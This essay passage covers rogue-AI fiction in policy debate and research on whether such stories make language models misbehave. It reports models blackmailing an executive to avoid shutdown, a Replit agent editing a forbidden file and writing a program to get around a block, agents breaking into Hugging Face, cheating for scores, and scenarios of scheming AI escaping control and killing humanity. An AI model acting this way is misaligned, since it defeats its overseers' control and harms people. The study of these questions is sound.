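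Carpenter slightly overstates how far the campaign kept away from science fiction. Her 2016 article cites two pieces that Wareham published in 2014, one praising the messages in *RoboCop* and the other headed "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". The campaigners seem to have avoided films when speaking to diplomats but used them to attract readers.

Critics said the name was a scare tactic, and Carpenter tested this in a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half the respondents answered questions about autonomous weapons, and the other half about "lethal robots" and "killer robots". Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly, and the wording made almost no difference.

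With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference is about six percentage points, so the name could still have a small effect. This appears to be the same survey that she and Young later analysed for signs that films had influenced people, so the two null results are probably not independent. The respondents were also members of the public, so the survey could not detect whether diplomats would find "killer robots" silly and stop listening, as the disarmament organisations had feared.

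In 2017 a writer for The Conversation overstated Carpenter's research, saying that research from the year before had shown the Terminator image to be a good way to get people engaged with policy on these weapons. Interviews with campaigners can show what campaigners believe about the image, but not how it affects other people.

### One picture, two uses

In May 2014, delegates from 87 countries met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. The *Wall Street Journal* announced "Judgment Day" for killer robots, and Reuters illustrated its report with an image from *The Terminator*. Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and said that he would be objective rather than demonise the weapons. Carpenter, who was there, took this as a dig at the campaigners. No campaigner mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in a speech, and the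 speakers who did were defending the weapons.

People on both sides of the argument have kept using pictures of the Terminator. The Royal Society observed in 2018 that many British news outlets favored the image when they wrote about AI safety. The same year, researchers on the Society's AI narratives project showed a slide with a picture of the Terminator at a meeting of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, to say how tired they were of seeing it.

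James Cameron used his own film to warn about AI in July 2023, when he said, "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen." Three years later, ABC News quoted the line as something he had said "recently", in an article that also called *The Terminator* "the prophecy of Arnold". In the 2023 interview, Cameron went on to talk about governments racing each other to build AI weapons, a worry that can be debated, but people repeat the claim that a film made in 1984 was right.

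An essay in Flux, by contrast, uses the film to argue that the risk from machines, "be they Skynet or Lemony Snicket", is low, and asks why Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork. In 2026 the Tech Policy Lab published a piece on Emily Bender's views titled "Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality".

A quick way to check such arguments is to remove the film and see what remains. Hardly anything remains of Cameron's slogan, but the *Flux* essay still makes a real argument, that no obvious path leads from models that predict the next word to an AI that could form a hostile intent or defeat every effort to contain it. The break-in at Hugging Face is relevant because the agents got past several barriers without any hostile intent, though they were a long way from defeating every effort to contain them.

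### Stories by people who are worried

Some people who think the danger is real have tried writing better fiction about it. *Slaughterbots* (2017) is a film of under eight minutes, made by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology. In it, a company boss demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. News reports then show swarms of the drones killing senators and students, and nobody knows who sent them. Russell appears as himself at the end and says that the component technologies already exist.

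The drones in *Slaughterbots* do exactly what somebody tells them, so it isn't a rogue-AI story. The horror comes from how cheap and anonymous killing has become. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted a showing in Geneva in November 2017, so by then the campaigners had become less reluctant to use fiction. The defence analyst Paul Scharre objected that the film leaves out the defences people would build against small drones. That is a fair criticism of the film as a forecast, but it would have been much less persuasive if it had shown nets stopping the drones.

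*AI 2027* (2025) looks more like a report than a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors describe month by month how an invented company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. One of the company's systems, Agent-4, develops goals its makers didn't intend, and it treats their rules roughly as a businessman treats regulations that cut into his profits. When the company finds evidence that Agent-4 is working against it, a committee has to decide whether to slow down while a Chinese rival is close behind.

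AI 2027 has two endings. If the committee votes to continue AI development at the current pace, AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, mainly because people are in the way. If it votes to slow down, humans stay in control, but a very small group of them holds most of the power. The committee's vote is the turning point, and the scenario has no scene in which an AI awakens or gives a speech.

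The third story is in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for halting the development of superhuman AI. A company called Galvanic sets a new model, Sable, to work on mathematical problems. Sable realizes that it will get more of what it wants if it escapes, so it copies itself out of the company, earns and steals money, and recruits people to work for it. Later it releases a disease that causes cancer, so that people desperate for cures will give it more and more computing power. Everyone eventually dies, although Sable never hates anyone.

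Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that people treat fiction as evidence, so a critic could ask why he was writing fiction himself eighteen years later. The book presents Sable's story as an example of how people might lose to a far more capable AI, not as a prediction of how they would lose. Similarly, someone who plays chess against a far stronger program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

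That answers the charge in principle, but readers remember plots better than caveats. Detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true exactly as told. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole chain is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. *AI 2027* could rightly reply that other chains lead to the same outcome, but that reply needs evidence about the outcome itself, which the story can't supply.

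The advocates have also kept more of the old conventions than one might expect. Agent-4 and Sable have names, make secret plans and win or lose the world in a single contest, and the reader gets to see the plan, which a real developer might never do. What has gone is malice and the lucky weakness that saves everyone in the last reel. (Some people worry that AI models will learn from these scenarios too.)

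There is a little evidence that officials read this fiction. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he worried about these matters and had read Kokotajlo's paper. Like Reed's remark about Biden, this shows that the story reached someone powerful, but not that he did anything differently.

### Do the stories help or harm the argument?

People who think the stories do harm by misleading the public can have opposite harms in mind. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) called for more varied stories to secure public confidence in what the technology could do. On this view, the Terminator does harm by making people trust AI too little. The longer report from the same project warned that false fears could lead governments to regulate too much, or spend time regulating something that would never need it. It also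 warned that false hopes could let an industry grow in harmful ways.

Researchers who fear losing control of AI complain instead that the film makes a serious danger sound childish. The best evidence for this is that the disarmament organisations refused to help. But people can get over the embarrassment. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and governments held a summit on AI safety that November.

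The Royal Society's case studies cover nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change, and deal mostly with non-fictional accounts. They make it plausible that a misleading story could distort a law on AI, but they don't include an example of this happening.

The nuclear case also gives some support to people who think frightening stories prepare us for a real danger. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought fear of nuclear power had been partly helpful, because it pushed the people who worked on it to build safety into their culture early. But that fear had real events behind it, first Hiroshima and later the accidents at Windscale and Chernobyl. The accidents would have made people take safety seriously even without frightening stories.

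*WarGames* is a better example of how a story can prepare people, provided someone then checks whether it is true. The film was useful because Reagan asked General Vessey whether it was true, and Vessey looked into it. If Vessey had simply agreed that the film was frightening, the government would have learned nothing about its computers.

Fear may also fail to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, their poor feel for exponential growth, and messages that don't connect to their own lives. They find that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They studied campaign messages rather than films, which give audiences a person to care about, but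 their findings still cast some doubt on the hope that a more accurate *Terminator* would start a movement.

Since 2023, the complaint that has had the most attention is that talk of doom distracts from harm AI is already doing. An editorial in *Nature* that year urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks, and called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. The interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) records a similar worry among experts about stories of superintelligence. One expert said that such stories being easy to tell doesn't mean they point to the greatest risk. The *Flux* essay adds that AI companies have a motive to warn about hypothetical threats, because doing so costs them much less than fixing the harm their products cause now.

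In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price answers the editorial by arguing that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to keep discussing extinction, but it doesn't show that the discussion takes no attention from other things. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested whether it does.

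*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run from February to June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks from AI, a second read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a fourth read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

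The doom headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment they also made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points, whereas distraction should have lowered those ratings. This effect faded in the third experiment. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

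One result suggests otherwise. In the second experiment, the doom headlines lowered ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses tested, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (adjusted P = 0.051). The third experiment found no such drop, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every kind of outcome rather than one at random. But it left out British participants, who had made up half of the second sample, so it can't rule out a small distracting effect in Britain.

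People who read about AI doom don't seem to stop caring about bias or lost jobs, so the simple version of the complaint looks wrong. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. But the experiments measured reactions to five headlines in one sitting, and nobody watched a film. More importantly, a person filling in a questionnaire can rate every problem as serious, while newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited time, so covering extinction can leave less room for present harms.

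The *Flux* writer's point about motives also holds, because a company could try to use talk of doom to distract the public whether or not the attempt works. In Biden's order, at least, fear of extinction didn't crowd out other concerns. By then Biden had watched a film about a rogue AI, and heads of AI companies had been warning of extinction for months. The order made developers share their safety tests, but Boak and O'Brien also describe provisions on scams, privacy, civil rights and workers, which followed pressure from unions and civil rights groups.

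## Do stories about rogue AI teach real AI systems to misbehave?

Developers train large language models on text that includes novels, film scripts, plot summaries and discussions of fictional AIs such as Skynet. Some researchers suspect that models misbehave partly because this text depicts AI systems misbehaving, a hypothesis they call self-fulfilling misalignment. Two studies from 2026 support the broader idea that what people write about AI affects how AI behaves, but neither shows that fiction in particular has this effect.

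### How a model could learn a part

To predict the next word well, a model in pretraining has to learn something about who is speaking. If a passage begins with Sherlock Holmes inspecting a muddy boot, a deduction probably comes next. If it begins with a ship's crew whispering about disconnecting their computer, the computer will probably resist, as computers usually do in such scenes. A model that can continue both passages has learned something about how detectives and computers behave in stories.

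*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model fresh from pretraining as simulating whatever person or process would produce the next words. Post-training then teaches it to simulate one character consistently, the helpful AI assistant. In *the void*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) pointed out how odd this was when developers first did it, since no such assistant existed and the training text contained no record of how one behaves. The developers' examples made the character polite but left most of its personality undefined. A model has to get the rest from somewhere else, possibly from stories about AI.

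A model can also learn how to act from a plain description. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that the company Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

Something similar happened by accident with Claude 4. Its training text included transcripts Anthropic had published from an experiment on deception, in which researchers told an earlier model made-up facts about its training, including that a chicken producer called Jones Foods was involved. An early version of Claude 4 sometimes mentioned Jones Foods and took on the character of the deceptive AI in the experiment, and Anthropic had to do extra work to stop it. This is good evidence that text about a misbehaving AI can affect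 a commercial model, but the text was a research scenario about Claude by name, which describes Claude much more directly than a film about HAL does.

### Turner's hypothesis

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the hypothesis in a March 2025 essay. He argued that training a powerful model to predict a blog post about how powerful models will have bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals itself. He worried about films, but also about research papers, forum posts and news stories, including those written by people trying to prevent the problem.

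Turner told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that the misbehaviour researchers find in models closely resembles what people had predicted online. The predictions may have caused the behaviour, but they may also have simply been right, or researchers may mostly find what they are looking for.

In one of his examples, researchers had estimated which passages of training text contributed most to a model's answer that it would rather stay switched on, and a scene with HAL ranked first. A reader of the essay then looked at the second-ranked passage, which has no AI in it. It describes a man dying of thirst who is too weak to crawl away from a snake. Most adventure stories have a character who doesn't want to die, so a model could learn about self-preservation even if its training text included no fictional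 computers.

### Four models and a multiple-choice test

In early 2026, Tice, Radmard and colleagues published the first controlled study of pretraining, *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four language models on text that differed mainly in its coverage of AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which is small by current standards. The first model learned from ordinary web text, and the second from that text with most discussion of AI removed. The third and fourth got the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in difficult situations. The AI behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

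The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from the people testing it. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

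The artificial documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents hadn't covered. The last column below gives results after all four models went through the same post-training.

| Training text | Misaligned answers, matching questions | Misaligned answers, held-out questions | Matching questions after post-training |
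|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The good-AI documents had by far the largest effect. The effect also appeared on the held-out questions and persisted after post-training, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

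The evidence that bad-AI text does harm is weaker. A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, and so would one that always picked the first option, because the researchers asked every question with the options in both orders. A score of 51% is therefore what one would expect from a model with no preference. On the held-out questions, the bad-AI documents made no difference.

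After post-training, the model trained on documents about AI behaving badly did better than the one that wasn't (27% against 35%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training, though they don't claim to know that this is what happened.

However, the timing of the bad-AI text matters. In further experiments, the researchers added a tenth as much of it, but only near the end of pretraining. These models chose the misaligned action 67% or 74% of the time, depending on how late the text was added, which is well above chance. After post-training, the rates were 45% and 46%, still worse than the ordinary model's. So bad-AI text concentrated late in pretraining can have a lasting harmful effect. Novels and film summaries are normally spread throughout pretraining, which is more like the condition in which the effect disappeared.

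### What the filter took out

The drop from 45% to 31% in the filtered model can't be attributed specifically to rogue-AI stories, although it looks like the best evidence against them because the researchers got it by removing text. Their filter removed discussion of AI in general, along with unfavourable mentions of non-human intelligent beings such as HAL. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which would include news about chatbots and research on deceptive AI as well as science fiction, and any of these could have caused the difference. The added documents have the same problem, because they mixed science-fiction passages and film summaries with research papers, news articles and lectures.

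The researchers came closest to testing fiction when they tried to improve models with stories alone. One version used public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. Another used 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented symbol for a name. Both did much worse than the documents that described AI systems in high-stakes situations. The researchers suggest that most of the text in a novel is scenery and plot, or that a small model can't apply what it learns from a novel to a decision about its own shutdown. If either explanation is right, stories about murderous computers may also have little effect, at least on a model of this size.

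Another reason for caution is that the researchers could afford to train each model only once, so some of the differences may be luck. The models were also too small to work as agents, and answering a multiple-choice question is very different from sending a blackmail email. The ICML machine-learning conference accepted *Alignment Pretraining* as a poster in 2026, so it has had some outside review, but the result is new and other researchers need to replicate it.

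### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

Anthropic studied the same question in a larger model that had already misbehaved. In its 2025 experiment, *Agentic Misalignment*, models blackmailed an executive at a fictional firm to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude 4 did this.

They considered three explanations. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour. Training for other skills, such as programming, might have caused it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, but in the blackmail test the model was working alone with a company's email.

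One piece of evidence came from a different test, which gives a model the chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". This makes sense if post-training taught good behaviour to a character called Claude and the model partly stops playing that character when it gets another name. Claude still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

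Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model expected of AI characters. They had a model write obviously fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. None of the stories was written to address blackmail. The researchers then trained a model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories, roughly a hundred novels' worth, and gave it some ordinary chat training. It misbehaved significantly less than a model that had only the chat training.

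A larger set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Some of the later stories showed an AI setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations, which the researchers call good "mental health". The researchers don't know whether the stories need to show this, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work. The fall to 19% can't be credited to fiction alone, because the documents about the constitution weren't stories.

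These results are hard to reconcile with the failure of the rewritten novels in Tice and colleagues' study. Anthropic's models were larger, and its stories explained why the AI acted as it did, whereas an AI character in a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn* may never need to explain its actions. The two groups also used different tests. It will be hard to tell which difference mattered until someone tries both kinds of story on the same model.

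Anthropic's evidence against the other two explanations is weaker than its evidence that stories help. The researchers gave several versions of a smaller model further training by trial and error, using only exercises meant to make it harmless, and the versions became better behaved. This counts against the idea that safety training itself rewarded blackmail. But the experiment didn't include long practice at programming and other tasks, so it provides little evidence about whether that practice could have had a bad side effect.

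### A cure doesn't identify the cause

The blackmail rate in Anthropic's experiment could have fallen as it did even if Claude had never read about a rogue AI like HAL. Suppose Claude learned about blackmail from crime novels in which all the blackmailers are human. The email test puts it in the position of an employee who is about to be sacked and has found out the boss's secret. Stories about honourable AI would still lower the blackmail rate, because the model would learn from them that an AI in this position doesn't behave like the blackmailers in the novels.

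Simon Lermen makes this argument in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (a hyperstition is a belief that makes itself true). He also suggests that trial-and-error training gave Claude a weak drive for power, which the good stories overwhelmed. Both explanations fit Anthropic's results as well as the science-fiction one does.

One of his readers replied that the experiment is still evidence about the cause, because it shows that expectations learned from documents can affect behaviour even after some ordinary post-training. The science-fiction explanation depends on this, so the result does make it more plausible. But the crime-novel explanation also depends on what the model learned in pretraining, so the result supports it equally well.

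Another of Anthropic's results shows that a fix can work without revealing what caused the problem. The researchers wrote conversations in which the user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations, with no stories about AI, worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of practice at resisting temptations like those in the test. That result doesn't mean Claude blackmailed people because it had read too little good advice.

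### From "most likely" to a headline

Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories". They gave this as a reason for trying the good stories but didn't test it. Later in the paper, they said they lacked complete explanations for several of their findings.

Anthropic said on social media that it believed "the original source" of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil", as quoted in Lermen's post. This claim is broader than the paper's in one way, since internet text includes research and forum posts as well as fiction. It is also stronger, because the paper describes where the model probably got its general expectations of AI, while the announcement gives the origin of a particular act. Anthropic hedged with "we believe", but readers who saw the announcement next to a link to the research could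 easily think the research had established this.

IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* went further in its headline, which gave the portrayal of AI in science fiction as the reason. The article quotes the sentence containing "most likely" and warns readers that the chatbot isn't reasoning, but the headline omits both the qualifier and the warning.

Lermen thinks the theory is suspiciously convenient for an AI company, because it blames other people's writing. The announcement is open to that criticism, but the paper mostly isn't, because its main conclusion is that Anthropic's own safety training had a gap. The internet would be at fault only for the behavior the model reverted to where that training fell short.

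### Does later training wash the stories out?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a stake in this question because critics say its scenario could teach AI systems to act like the villain in it. The group replied that post-training shapes a model's behavior much more than pretraining does. Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be and not like the Terminator. It also seems to share its maker's interest in animal rights, a trait few fictional robots have.

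AI Futures also discussed the clearest experiment on the subject at the time. Anthropic researchers had trained one model on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats to get a better score, and another on documents saying that it never does. The first model cheated more, but even simple post-training aimed at the model's behaviour sharply reduced the cheating. AI Futures added that these documents were far more prominent in the model's training than a story on the internet would be.

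This is convincing as a general account of chatbots, but Claude 4 turned out to be a poor example, because Anthropic later attributed that model's blackmail to a gap in post-training. One reader of the reply had already suggested that an AI may fall back on characters it learned earlier when a situation is different enough from anything in post-training.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who later contributed to *Teaching Claude Why*, argued in a comment on nostalgebraist's essay that post-training affects a model's character far more than writing about misaligned AI does. For a model that could turn out to have either a good or a bad character, he thought such writing might multiply the odds of the bad one by about four ("a couple bits"), while post-training would shift the odds toward the good one by many factors of ten.

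A reply in the discussion of *the void* pointed out what this leaves out, which is a bad character that behaves well during training. Some made-up odds show why it matters. Suppose that pretraining leaves a model with these chances of ending up as each of three characters:

- an honest helper, 100
- an open villain, 1
- a schemer who behaves well until the training is over, 1

Rogue-AI stories multiply the odds of the villain and the schemer by four, so the ratio of helper to villain to schemer goes from 100:1:1 to 100:4:4. Post-training then penalises bad answers, which divides the villain's odds by a million and nearly eliminates the villain, as Hubinger expected. Post-training doesn't change the schemer's odds, because the schemer gives the same answers as the helper. The schemer's odds against the helper therefore stay at 4 to 100, four times what they were before the stories.

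Nobody has measured such odds in a real model, and a model may not contain separate characters to count. But the example shows how both sides could be right. Post-training can outweigh the influence of stories in the situations where it tests the model's behaviour, and leave that influence unchanged in others.

### A test that reads like a thriller

The executive in the blackmail test is having an affair, a detail that thriller readers would recognize as a setup for blackmail. nostalgebraist objected that such scenarios are so artificial that it is unclear what real situation they are meant to represent, and that Claude will play along with almost any story it is given. Kutasov and colleagues now accept part of this objection. They say Claude treats the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continues it as such stories usually go.

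To test whether the plot was responsible, nostalgebraist rewrote the scenario to make it duller. The staff became more professional, and the only threat to Claude was that one product would switch to a rival's model. Claude blackmailed someone in 1 of 30 runs, but in about half of the runs it still tried to stop the change, for example by leaking the affair to other employees or inventing technical problems. This surprised nostalgebraist, who could no longer see any dramatic role in the scenario for Claude to play.

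Then nostalgebraist deleted one instruction, which told Claude to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In ten runs of one rewritten version, Claude no longer tried to preserve itself. With the original, more dramatic plot, it still resorted to blackmail after the instruction was removed. The samples are tiny and nostalgebraist called the work quick and dirty, but the result is interesting because the instruction could have affected Claude in two ways. It sounds like a line from an essay on AI risk, so it may have cued the model to act like the AI in such essays. It also tells the model to care about continuing, and a model that follows instructions might do so without being influenced by fiction.

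The philosopher Costa (2026) argues in *The Ghost in the Grammar* that researchers' habit of describing models in human terms affects how they build and interpret such tests. On this view, it isn't surprising that a scenario written around jealousy, secrets and survival gets a human-sounding response. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the tests in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, agreeing with Anthropic that Claude shouldn't blackmail anyone even in an unrealistic situation. That is a sensible standard for a product, but it doesn't help identify the cause of the behavior, because a test that resembles a story is a poor way to find out whether models need a story to misbehave.

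### Would a model misbehave without the stories?

A science-fiction writer who commented on the article in Transformer thought the theory was mistaken. The writer argued that fictional machines seek power and resist being switched off because this makes sense given their goals, and that real ones will do it for the same reason, even without the stories.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit this view well, since they were trying to pass a test that involved no affair and no villain. AI Futures gives a smaller example from the software company Replit. An AI agent there edited a file it had been told not to change, because that was the easiest way to finish its task. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to edit the file for it.

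Some models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement would have carried on the same task, which is harder to explain by their goals. These models seem more like characters in a story, though not necessarily one about a machine. Different kinds of misbehaviour may well have different causes, with incentives behind most of the cheating and imitation behind some of the more dramatic behaviour.

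### An experiment that would isolate fiction

Researchers could test the role of fiction by removing it and leaving everything else. They would need to train at least four versions of the same model from scratch:

1. One learns from ordinary text.
2. One learns from the same text without novels, scripts and plot summaries in which an AI turns on people. News and research about AI stay in.
3. One learns from text without the news and research about AI risk, but with the fiction left in.
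4. One learns from text without an equal amount of fiction about human blackmailers, traitors and murderers.

In each case, they would replace the removed text with unrelated writing of the same kind and length, then give all the models the same post-training. They would test the models on both routine office tasks and dramatic ones. If only the second model behaved better than the first, rogue-AI stories would be the cause. An improvement in the third would point to writing about AI risk, and an improvement in the fourth to depictions of ordinary human villainy. If all four behaved equally badly, incentives would look like a better explanation.

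The sorting would be difficult because a newspaper article about AI policy may include a paragraph on Skynet, and a review of *The Terminator* may discuss real weapons. The researchers would also have to train each version several times to rule out luck. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one of their models at about $35,000, so five runs of each version would cost $700,000. Models of that size can't do office work, and larger ones would cost much more.

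A cheaper experiment would start from one finished model and add different kinds of story at the end of pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that text has an unusually strong effect at that stage, so the experiment could show whether fiction can change a model's behaviour. For the same reason, it would probably exaggerate the effect of the fiction already in the training text.

### Filtering stories, labelling them or writing better ones

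Developers needn't wait for that experiment, because some of the proposed remedies take little effort. In his 2025 essay, Turner proposed filtering out text about rogue AI before training and giving more weight to favourable text, according to *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*. But a filtered model would know less about AI. In a forum discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers wrote that they don't expect to recommend filtering, partly because such a model would be worse at helping with safety research and advising policymakers about the risks. Alek Westover of Redwood Research proposes the narrower step of removing discussions of the security measures that developers use to catch misbehaving models. That makes sense whether or not stories affect a model's character, since a model trying to evade those measures would have to work them out for itself.

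A second option is to keep the stories but label them during training as examples of good or bad AI behaviour. According to Transformer, filtering helps only if it catches about 90% of the harmful examples, whereas a model trained on enough labelled examples can learn to recognise bad ones that nobody labelled.

The third option is to add stories about AI systems that behave well. One organisation received a $5,000 grant to explore an "AI fiction publishing house" for this purpose. Anthropic already does something like it, and says it has applied the techniques in *Teaching Claude Why* to every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5. This training seems to reduce a model's other abilities only slightly. In Tice and colleagues' study, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven standard tests.

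None of these remedies requires novelists to stop writing about murderous computers. Turner added a note to his essay saying that people who are pessimistic about AI should keep sharing their views, and that their silence would make no difference among trillions of words of training text. AI Futures likewise calls its own scenario a drop in the ocean. If rogue-AI stories do turn out to harm models, the companies that choose the training text can fix the problem much more easily than the writers can.
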